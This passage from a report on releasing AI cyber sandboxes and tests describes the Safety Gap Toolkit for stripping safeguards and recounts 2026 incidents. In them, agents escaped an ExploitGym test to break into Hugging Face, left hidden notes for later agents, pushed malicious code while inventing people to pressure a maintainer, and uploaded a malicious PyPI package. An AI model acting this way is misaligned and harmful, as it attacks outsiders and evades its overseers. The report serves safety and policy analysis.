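As models improve, withholding solutions probably does less to prevent training. Normann and colleagues gave their teacher model the hidden solutions for some runs but not others. Models trained on the runs without solutions scored higher (73.2% compared with 65.2%), perhaps because those runs showed how to explore a machine and recover from mistakes. CTF-Dojo's weaker teacher models needed hints to produce enough successful runs, but this one did not.

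Teams have also begun to release complete training kits. *MiMo-V2.6* came with about 1,000 vulnerability tasks, their graders, the training software and a nine-billion-parameter model. On Xiaomi's own test, that model scored 5.7 before any of the company's training, 31.3 after imitating Xiaomi's larger models and 47.0 after practising on the released tasks. The test closely resembles the practice tasks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

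Defenders can train models in the same way. *CyberFactory* (2026) presents an open method for training models to find and repair flaws, and a model trained with it. *NetForge RL* (2026) describes a simulated network where three defending agents learn to stop an attacking one. The attacker learns too, because a defender that practises against a fixed opponent may learn only to beat that opponent. Some defensive training environments therefore produce attackers as a by-product, although this simulation is abstract enough that its attacker would need much more work before it could threaten a real network.

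### OpenAI's deliberately harmful gpt-oss

To decide whether it was safe to publish the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI's researchers used this kind of training to try to make the model as dangerous as they could, reasoning that a determined attacker would do the same. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

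They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. For cybersecurity, they then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a terminal and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The training achieved little. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and the model did no better than OpenAI's o3 on any of the cybersecurity tests. On five small cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it had hints. Removing the model's refusals made no difference on the cybersecurity tasks because it had never refused them. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general skills of this kind.

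The biology training had more effect, partly because the original model refused many of those questions. The trained version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. The two were about equal on outside tests. The training material included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a test published to measure dangerous knowledge.

OpenAI released gpt-oss but withheld the version it had trained to be harmful, and described that training only in outline. Its researchers acknowledged that they might have underestimated the danger because their training set was small and their agent framework simple. They had not given the rival open-weight models the same training, so those models could have been more dangerous than the comparison suggested. They also warned that small increases in risk from successive releases could add up to a large one.

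The comparison with o3 is much less reassuring now. The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, which puts them well ahead of o3, a model from early 2025. Public training sets have grown too. Xiaomi alone released about four times as many tasks as OpenAI used, and the Google service those tasks came from has records of tens of thousands of confirmed flaws. A team repeating the study today would also have better frameworks.

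The study's other lesson, that practice on hacking tasks adds little to a model that has already had extensive general training, may still hold. The large gains of 2026 were mostly in small models, which had more room to improve. Xiaomi's biggest model did rise from 0.2% to 17.8% between generations on ExploitGym, a test of writing working attacks. But the company changed much else about the model at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the hacking practice.

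### The Safety Gap Toolkit

A tool is hardest to divide into safe and dangerous parts when it has to do something harmful to take its measurement. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, published such a tool in 2025. It tests an open-weight model, removes the model's safeguards and tests it again to find out what it can do without them (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025).

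It needs two numbers for each version of the model. One is the model's accuracy *a* on WMDP, and the other is the share *c* of openly dangerous requests that it answers instead of refusing. The product of the two estimates the model's usable dangerous capability, and the *safety gap* is how much that product rises when the safeguards are gone:

gap = (a × c) without safeguards − (a × c) with safeguards

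A model that answers 70% of the exam correctly and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests scores 0.035. If it complies with 95% after the change and its accuracy slips to 68%, its score rises to 0.646, a gap of about 0.61. The measure is rough, because a model that knows nothing would still score about 0.25 if it guessed on every four-option question and never refused.

The team measured models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened with size. Larger models know more, so removing their safeguards exposes more knowledge. A developer who tests only the version with safeguards would miss the gap. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, public reports from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not indicate that the companies had tested their models without safeguards.

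The toolkit's developers withheld some material. They wrote 1,111 dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, and published them without answers. Realistic questions with expert answers would have made a more direct test, but the developers thought publishing such a test could be a serious security risk. They did include the code that removes the safeguards, because users need it to measure the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them.

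The code probably added little risk when it came out, because its methods had already been published and "uncensored" copies of popular models were already available for download. It mainly made removing safeguards more convenient. Anyone, including an attacker, can apply it to a new model soon after the model's release, then use the toolkit's tests to check whether the safeguards are gone and whether the model still gives good answers.

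A team could publish only the tests, which would work on any two versions of a model, and give the removal code only to approved developers. Outsiders would then need an uncensored copy made by somebody else, and could not be sure what else that person had changed. This drawback would make it hard to justify withholding methods that are already public. Withholding would be easier to justify for a new method that defeats a safeguard nobody has broken before. The toolkit's developers have invited others to contribute new removal methods, so its risk depends partly on what people add.

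### Safer materials and what they cost

Most sandboxes would still work with less dangerous material in them. Qu and colleagues, who tested coding agents for actions that go beyond what the user authorised, acknowledged that someone could use their scenarios to provoke such actions in an agent that people rely on. They argued in their 2026 ethics statement that the risk was limited because every password and key in the scenarios is fake, their rules describe how to detect a harmful action rather than how to carry out an attack, and they present the release as an evaluation tool.

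The first two are useful design choices. The third is only a label, which an attacker can ignore.

Invented secrets reduce realism only a little if the test just checks whether an agent copies a password into the wrong file. They reduce it more if researchers want to know what the agent would do with the password, because a fake one doesn't unlock anything. A team can fix this by setting up a mock database that accepts the fake password. Some models may still notice that a password looks made up and behave better as a result.

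*Fictional targets* protect real organisations but leave out much of what makes real organisations difficult to attack or defend. Zero Energy, for example, has no real users. A network copied from a real company would be more realistic, but anyone who downloaded it could practise attacking that company.

Patched flaws, like those in ExploitGym, are less useful to attackers than unknown ones, though they remain dangerous wherever people have not installed the patch. The flaws and their fixes are also public, so they may be in a model's training data, which would contaminate the test. Planted flaws, like those in CyberForge, avoid both problems because they exist only in the sandbox and have not appeared in training data. But a planted flaw may be easier to spot than one a programmer made by accident.

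Detection rules can find only what someone thought to look for. Qu and colleagues' rules miss anything the sandbox does not record, including effects on other computers over the network. They also count every file that an agent adds or deletes without instruction as overreach, even if the user would have welcomed the change. A human reviewer would make fewer of these mistakes but could not read 10,000 runs.

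Some risks remain even with harmless materials. Of the 1,000 scenarios that Qu and colleagues built, 26 led to overreach in at least 80% of the framework-model pairings tested on them. Although that shortlist contains no real secrets, it would interest anyone who wants to make an agent misbehave. The team could have shown the 26 scenarios to the agents' developers first and published them later.

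These choices also do little to prevent training. Safe materials limit what somebody can copy out of a sandbox, but a model can still learn a skill in it. Normann and colleagues trained a small model on invented Linux machines with randomly generated passwords and file names and only well-known weaknesses, and its score more than doubled.

### Measuring how far the skill carries

How much that matters depends on whether a skill learned in a sandbox works elsewhere. Results from other sandboxes suggest that such skills often carry over only to similar tasks. Normann and colleagues trained a model that succeeded every time on new examples of the weaknesses it had practised, but in only two of ten attempts on the one type they had left out of training. The smaller of Xiaomi's two main models scored 95.1% on CyberGym, where the task is to cause a crash, but only 6.0% on ExploitGym, where it is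 to produce a working attack. ExploitGym is also harder, which explains at least part of the gap.

Failed attempts also matter less in a sandbox than on a real network. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That may be practical for someone searching a program's code in private, but an intruder who fails hundreds of times on a live system is likely to be noticed. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for analysing how a training environment connects to real systems. A closer match should better prepare both defenders and attackers trained in the environment for a real network.

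A direct experiment would start with three copies of one open-weight model. Researchers would leave the first unchanged, train the second on ordinary programming tasks and train the third in the published sandbox, using equal computing power for both trained copies. The second copy is a control, because any extra practice may make an agent better at planning and using tools. All three would attempt new tasks from the sandbox, then attack exact replicas of real company networks, made with the owners' consent and disconnected from the internet. Security staff would watch for intruders, and each agent would get one attempt per network.

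The results might look like these invented ones:

| Version of the model | New sandbox tasks solved | Real networks broken into |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 30% | 10% |
| Programming practice | 40% | 13% |
| Sandbox practice | 60% | 16% |

Practice in the sandbox raised scores more than programming practice did, by 20 points on the sandbox's own tasks and three on the real networks, so 15% of the gain carried over. Detecting a three-point difference would take roughly 2,200 independent attempts with each version of the model. The researchers would need fewer if every version attacked the same networks, but they would still need far more than a few willing companies. They could begin with real programs instead of whole networks, using flaws discovered after the model's training ended. They would also have to keep the trained weights private, at least until they knew the result.

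The same three models should then try to find and repair flaws in the same systems. If sandbox practice raised successful repairs by ten points and break-ins by three, the case for publishing the sandbox would be much stronger than if the figures were reversed.

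## What happens when a test reaches the real world

A sandbox can cause harm even if nobody misuses it. An agent may get out of the test, or the person running it may connect it to a real system by mistake. OpenAI, UK AISI and Anthropic all disclosed such accidents in the summer of 2026. All three have security staff, which most people who download a sandbox do not have.

### ExploitGym and its missing answer key

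The best-known accident happened during a test on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026. Researchers at four universities and institutes, led by the University of California, Berkeley, designed it. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped run some experiments. The team argued in its announcement that the responsible course was to measure models' hacking abilities "rigorously and openly".

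The tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to build an attack that reads a protected flag.

With standard defences off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. When the team repeated those tasks with the defences on, the successes fell to 45 and 21. The models also captured 69 and 90 further flags, which the team did not count because the models had used flaws other than the assigned one. Huang (2026), in *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam*, sees these captures as a forecast of what happened in July. They were a milder form of it, since the agents were still attacking the program they had been given.

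According to Huang, the team put its code on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence. The first version has 869 of the tasks, along with a filter that lets agents install software without full internet access. The answers are harder to find. Each run generates a new flag, so a flag from an earlier run is useless. The team has no complete set of working attacks, and for many tasks nobody had written one, although some of the Linux flaws came from a Google programme that already had attacks for them. A second AI agent also reviews each success and is supposed to reject copies of known attacks.

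### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. It had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to see what the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but on 8 July they got online through a shared internal service that was meant only to supply software packages. Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. They broke in between 11 and 13 July, using login credentials left exposed online and flaws they found in Hugging Face's systems.

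OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data, including files from CyberGym, the earlier test that supplied many of ExploitGym's tasks. They altered code in one private repository, but the change never reached the live service. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face still had to investigate a serious intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

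Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own network. A day later, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July.

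Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signals. In May, agents in training had used the package service to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

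OpenAI thinks impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Wang and colleagues had warned that some of the flaws might not be exploitable, and 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. A design fault can therefore make a test dangerous as well as inaccurate.

The research model's training also contributed to the incident. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and had sometimes unintentionally rewarded it for cheating. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

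OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, removed the package service from the test environment and stopped all work with the research model. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. AI monitors check models' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or intrusion, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI says these monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The pause rule may matter more than the monitors, because someone received an alert in June and let the run continue.

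### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

UK AISI's accident happened while the institute was comparing two cyber ranges. It had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so the accident involved no escape. The developers' filters against hacking were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

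In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference is less informative than it looks because the runs were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

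Some prompts wrongly led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. It is unclear what the agent believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

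Anthropic had an accident in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic replayed parts of that run with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as readily as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a replica of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

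A publisher therefore cannot rely on an agent to stop when there are signs that its targets are real. Signs that the attack is unauthorised may work better with some models. When Anthropic replayed a different accident and added such signs, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

### Running a test that somebody else built

Both accidents were among four that Anthropic found in its own records, and these four are the closest parallel to running a downloaded sandbox. An outside partner had built all four tests. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

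In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Opus 4.7 found the real company, assumed it was part of the exercise, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

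Anthropic did not notice any of these accidents as they happened. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them but missed one from January 2026, which came to light in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Somebody testing an agent at home may not keep transcripts, let alone search them, and might learn of an accident only when the victim complains.

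### Are ordinary users in more danger or less?

An ordinary user's mistake has already contributed to a real attack. UK AISI's collection of tests includes a version of Wang and colleagues' CyberGym that anyone can start with a short command, and the software downloads the 236 gigabytes of task data if the user doesn't have it. A user had put a copy of CyberGym online through Modal, a company that rents out computing power, without requiring a password. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief saying that this let "anyone on the internet" run code in the customer's sandboxes. OpenAI's agents found the copy, took control of it and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

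Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the original CyberGym does not have the entry point that the customer exposed. Modal's own isolation also held. The publisher released something reasonably safe and a user made it less safe, which will happen to any popular sandbox.

On the other hand, most users run models with their safeguards on. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three accidents it studied in depth. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents tried to break into infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the software and instructions customers get. OpenAI's agents were also more likely to join the exchange of notes the longer they worked, and few hobbyists can afford OpenAI's reasoning budgets.

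Open-weight models lack these filters. They are also weaker at hacking, but that will not protect users for long. If they stay six to seven months behind, they should match the GPT-5.6 Sol of July 2026 by early 2027. Whether they would be as persistent as OpenAI's research model depends on their training.

Many sandboxes, such as those with dummy tools, are safe with any model because nothing in them can reach the outside world. Accidents are therefore mostly a concern with cyber ranges and other tests in which the agent can run its own commands.

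Even a very small risk per run can add up when many people use a sandbox. Suppose one run in 100,000 ends in an attack on an outsider. If 500 people each ran ExploitGym's 869 released tasks once, they would make 434,500 runs and could expect about four attacks. A publisher who ran the whole set once before release would have less than a 1% chance of seeing one.

### What the Inspect toolkit leaves to its users

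Shared isolation software saves each user from building a sandbox from scratch. UK AISI's Inspect sandboxing toolkit has three plug-ins. One uses Docker Compose to run a few containers and is the easiest to start with. Another uses Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers, for larger and more complex environments. The third uses Proxmox to run virtual machines, which AISI recommends for high-risk tests.

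Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it, which keeps those commands separate from the software that controls the test. The institute has helped the American government's AI testing centre and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, adopt the toolkit. If one of these users finds a gap in the isolation, a single fix can protect everyone who updates, but an undiscovered gap would be present in all of their sandboxes. The institute acknowledged that an agent might one day attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox.

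The user still has to decide how much isolation a test needs. A written protocol helps, but the institute designed it for discussions between a technical lead and a senior manager responsible for the risk, so a student working alone has to play both roles.

UK AISI's own accident shows why the decision to allow internet access matters. Its agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack the institute's systems. The isolation worked, but the institute had given the agents internet access. It says it had accepted that risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is building monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

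### Do withheld answers become a target?

Some publishers keep a test's answers private to prevent cheating, but this gives an agent something to steal. OpenAI's agents made a considerable effort to get private CyberGym files, including a 731-megabyte file in one user's account. The company that hosts such files may also have to guard them, even though it did not design the test and may not know what they contain.

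Publishing the answers would remove the reason to break in, but it would ruin the test for any agent with internet access. OpenAI says most of the cheating it sees already consists of looking up answers on public websites or in a project's earlier versions. Published answers are a problem for an offline agent only if they were in its training data.

Publication also would not have removed the temptation in ExploitGym, where many of the answers did not exist and agents acted on a guess that somebody had them. Agents sometimes look for files they need for a task, too. One of the agents that misbehaved in May had a spreadsheet task that linked to files it could not open, and another needed a missing protein database. A publisher can reduce the temptation by including every file a task needs and by generating new flags, as ExploitGym does. If reference solutions exist, they are safest on a machine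 with no connection to the internet or to the tests.

### Defaults a publisher could ship

Many users never change a program's default settings, so a publisher can prevent some accidents by choosing good defaults. Each of these defaults addresses something that went wrong in 2026.

| Default | What it would help prevent | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| No network, with all software and files included | Agents reaching real systems | A program in the sandbox tries to connect to outside addresses, and the run starts only if every attempt fails |
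| A clean environment for every run, with no shared storage | Agents leaving notes for later agents | One run saves a marker and the next searches for it |
| No connections from other computers without a password | Strangers using the sandbox, as with the CyberGym copy | A second computer tries to connect |
| A list of permitted targets, with invented names | Attacks on a real company with the same name | A script checks every name and address against public records |
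| A label on unsolved tasks, and a way for the agent to report that a task is impossible | Agents hunting for answers elsewhere | Compare rule-breaking with and without the option |
| A time limit, and an automatic stop if the agent tries to leave | Long unsupervised runs | A scripted agent makes a forbidden attempt, and the team times the shutdown |

The connection check would probably have caught the mistake in Anthropic's tests, where the internet was open. It might have missed OpenAI's problem, because the agents' direct connections failed as intended and they got out through another service. Including the software in the download deals with that problem better, since the sandbox then doesn't need a package service.

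Some of these defaults make a test less informative. Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new ExploitGym tasks after the two-hour limit, so a strict time limit understates what it can do. Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up early because it judged a flaw unexploitable, and an official way to report that judgment might encourage it to give up early. Unsolved tasks best reveal a new model's progress, so a publisher could leave them out of the standard set but let users with stronger isolation add them.

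Repeating ordinary runs is a poor way to test the whole package. If *n* independent runs pass without an accident, the team can be 95% confident only that the true accident rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take around 300,000 runs without an accident.

A team would learn more by making accidents likely where they can do no harm. It could put the sandbox inside a second closed network with a fake dataset website that hosts a tempting answer file. It would then switch off one default at a time, give a strong model an impossible task, and record how often the agent reached the file and whether the automatic stop worked. The results would be only a rough guide to behaviour on the real internet, because the agent might realise that the website is fake. In Anthropic's replicas of its PyPI accident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos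 5.1 did harmful things only after stating that the environment was simulated.

The publisher should also test whether users set up the sandbox safely. It could ask 20 people from outside the team to install it on their own machines, then inspect their setups before anyone connects a capable model. If three of them had opened the network to get something working, the publisher would know which instruction or missing file to fix. The publisher could also list in the release notes the strongest model the team had tested in the sandbox, so that anyone using a newer model would know the sandbox's isolation had not been tested against it.

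## What the rules for dual-use research suggest

Even a publisher who gives a sandbox every sensible default may have nobody to ask whether it should be public. Two older fields, software security and biology, have more experience with that decision. People who find flaws in software usually publish them after giving the maker time to write a patch. Biologists also publish nearly all their work, but they and their governments sometimes delay a paper, withhold data or refuse to fund an experiment. They call research *dual-use* if it could serve both protective and harmful purposes. Some AI sandboxes contain software flaws and others contain questions about viruses, and following the two precedents can lead to opposite decisions about the same release.

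### The bird flu and horsepox papers

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in the United States. The teams wanted to find out whether the virus could cause a human pandemic, so they worked with ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. In December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

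Flu researchers soon agreed to stop such experiments while governments considered new rules. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the halt lasted until January 2013, and the US government released new policies for work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens a month later.

The shortened papers never appeared. Health officials and vaccine researchers would still have needed the details, and experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for deciding who should get them. The American board also received revised manuscripts and new information, including evidence that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed. It then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both papers were out by June.

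Partial release failed in this case largely because nobody had set up a system in advance for deciding who could see the details. The same could happen to a team that announces an alarming result from a sandbox and promises the details to approved researchers before working out how to approve them. The board needed about three months and better data to change its mind, and it could do so only because the papers were not yet out.

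A Canadian team rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may have died out in nature, from DNA fragments that it ordered for about $100,000. An American drug company funded the work in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine. The US rules of the time did not apply, because they covered federally funded research on 15 listed agents, and horsepox was not one of them. The decision whether to publish the method therefore fell largely to the journal *PLOS ONE*, whose dual-use committee approved the paper before it came out in 2018. By then reporters had already made the idea public, so rejecting the paper would have held back only the method.

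### American policy from 2024 to 2026

Much of the later argument has been about *gain-of-function* research, which alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous, for instance to learn which natural changes to watch for. In May 2024 the White House issued rules that required special review for more of these experiments, though *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) describes them as narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the rules an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but was disappointed that the public would get no detailed information about the experiments under review.

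The policy was due to take effect in May 2025 (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *New policy would boost oversight of risky research*, 2024). That month President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded research of this kind and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts found the order's wording so vague that it might also stop low-risk studies.

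The replacement took more than 14 months. The United States Government (2026) issued it on 20 July 2026, and it works from risks instead of a list of pathogens. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct one. Research that could *potentially* produce such an outcome can still get money, but it has to go through these steps:

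1. The scientist in charge states in writing whether the proposal could lead to one of the outcomes.
2. If it could, a committee at the scientist's institution helps to assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
3. A single national review body studies the plan and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. Urgent cases should take no more than 30 days.
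4. The funding agency decides. If it pays for the project, the institution's committee checks the work at least once a year.

The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not risky. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The body must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which partly addresses Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 rules.

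Reactions to the policy were mixed. Lipsitch said it could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, while the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thought the government meant to discourage infectious disease research. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but warned that stopping such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's strategy chief said the country should spend money on safe facilities and training instead.

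The new system was slow to start. In November 2026 Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for its researchers, still showed potentially dangerous projects as paused until NIH, the main American funder of medical research, set its own requirements. By then, some of these projects had been waiting well over a year, and the national body might eventually decide they were safe.

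Almost none of this applies to an AI sandbox. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even software that designs new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. It applies once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that officials chose to monitor AI in biology through an interagency group rather than ban funding for it. The policy therefore does not require developers of biology questions for AI models, or developers of cyber ranges, to ask anyone's permission before publishing them.

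### Some 40,000 candidate poisons

Scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, showed in 2022 how much a computational project can produce without any laboratory work. The company uses AI to design possible medicines and normally has its software avoid toxic molecules. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, its scientists had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed some 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which had been in the training data. Many of the rest appeared to be new.

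Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described the experiment in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, but withheld the new molecules and some details of the method. They had not made any of the molecules or worked out how to make them. The 40,000 molecules are therefore predictions, and some may be harmless or impossible to produce. Someone who wanted to use one as a poison would still need ingredients, equipment and chemical skill.

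In Bostrom's terms, the scientists accepted an idea hazard to avoid a data hazard. Anyone who read the paper learned that drug-discovery software could do this, and a competent chemist with similar software could probably repeat it. The scientists acknowledged that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. But by publishing, they warned officials and other companies about a risk that few of them had considered. A sandbox team can make the same choice by reporting that an agent broke into a network, and how often, while keeping the transcripts private.

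### Three releases of AI biology work

WMDP, a set of questions that tests models for dangerous knowledge, was published without its most sensitive material. It was meant partly to help researchers remove dangerous knowledge from models, which would have been harder if only a few laboratories had the questions. But the filtering took out some of the material that would best distinguish a dangerous model from one with broad general knowledge. Anyone can also train a model on the published questions, as OpenAI did when it deliberately made gpt-oss harmful.

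The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many with images, about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test, kept the questions realistic and restricted access to them. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Several AI companies have since reported results on the test, so a restricted benchmark can still become a common measure. However, sceptics must ask for permission to check whether the questions are fair.

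Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the third release in *Science*, a study of the software that DNA suppliers use to spot orders for dangerous genes. AI tools can redesign a harmful protein so that its genetic sequence looks unfamiliar, and the team found that some redesigned sequences got past the software. The team privately told the software's makers about the flaw, and they wrote patches. The patched programs caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to code for working proteins.

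*Science* printed the findings but let the team keep the riskier data and code out of the public version. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, stores the withheld material in tiers by hazard. It checks who is asking and why, and successful applicants sign an agreement. The team also gave the non-profit money to keep the service running. This arrangement, called *managed access*, was not available to the H5N1 researchers in 2012.

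| Release | Public | Restricted | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Filtered questions and answers | Nothing that remains in the test | Less realistic, and open to training |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Methods and scores | The full question set | Outsiders need permission to check it |
| DNA-screening study | Findings and general methods | Riskier data and code, in tiers | Somebody has to review requests for years |

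Managed access probably suits a cyber range better than filtering does, because removing the range's exploitable flaws leaves an agent with nothing to attack. A team can remove the most dangerous tenth of a question set and still have a usable test.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

Even a team that keeps its test private has to decide how much to say about the results. The industry group behind Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information into three tiers, based on discussions among experts and its member companies:

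| Who should get it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The research question, general methods, main findings, limitations, full results on public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Complete threat models, detailed methods, the techniques used to improve a model's performance |
| Those responsible for safeguarding against the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private question sets |

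Results can change the tier. For example, companies should normally name the models they tested, but not if that would point criminals towards an especially vulnerable one. They can share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

The forum also reports that some experts think a company should disclose more when it claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This is sensible, because outsiders can then check a claim that the company wants to be true, and the details are less likely to help anyone do harm. But a company whose model crosses a danger threshold may keep most of the potentially harmful information private. The public would then have the least evidence about the most important results, and would have to trust the company or a government agency.

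The tiers are about biology, and cybersecurity researchers already publish far more than the tiers would allow. A team that applied them to Cybench would probably share the agent framework only with trusted experts, since a framework is a way to improve a model's performance. The forum admits that experts disagree about techniques for improving performance, and that many want them to be public. It suggests publishing less specific information, such as how many hours the team spent on improvements.

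### Who could act, and how fast a fix spreads

*Shevlane and Dafoe* wrote partly in response to AI researchers who were borrowing conclusions from software security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first thought models like GPT-2 were not dangerous and criticised OpenAI for delaying its release. When his own team published a model, he said such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether openness helps defenders depends on facts about attackers and defenders, so researchers have to look for those facts in each field.

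Their factors give different answers for a cyber range built on patched flaws and a set of practical questions about viruses with expert answers:

| Factor | Cyber range | Virology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get the same knowledge elsewhere? | Often, since the flaws and patches are public | Textbook facts, yes. Practical judgement is harder to find |
| Is it enough to act on? | Nearly, with a capable model | No, since an attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and manual skill |
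| Does a good fix exist? | Usually, and often within weeks | For some viruses. HIV still has no vaccine |
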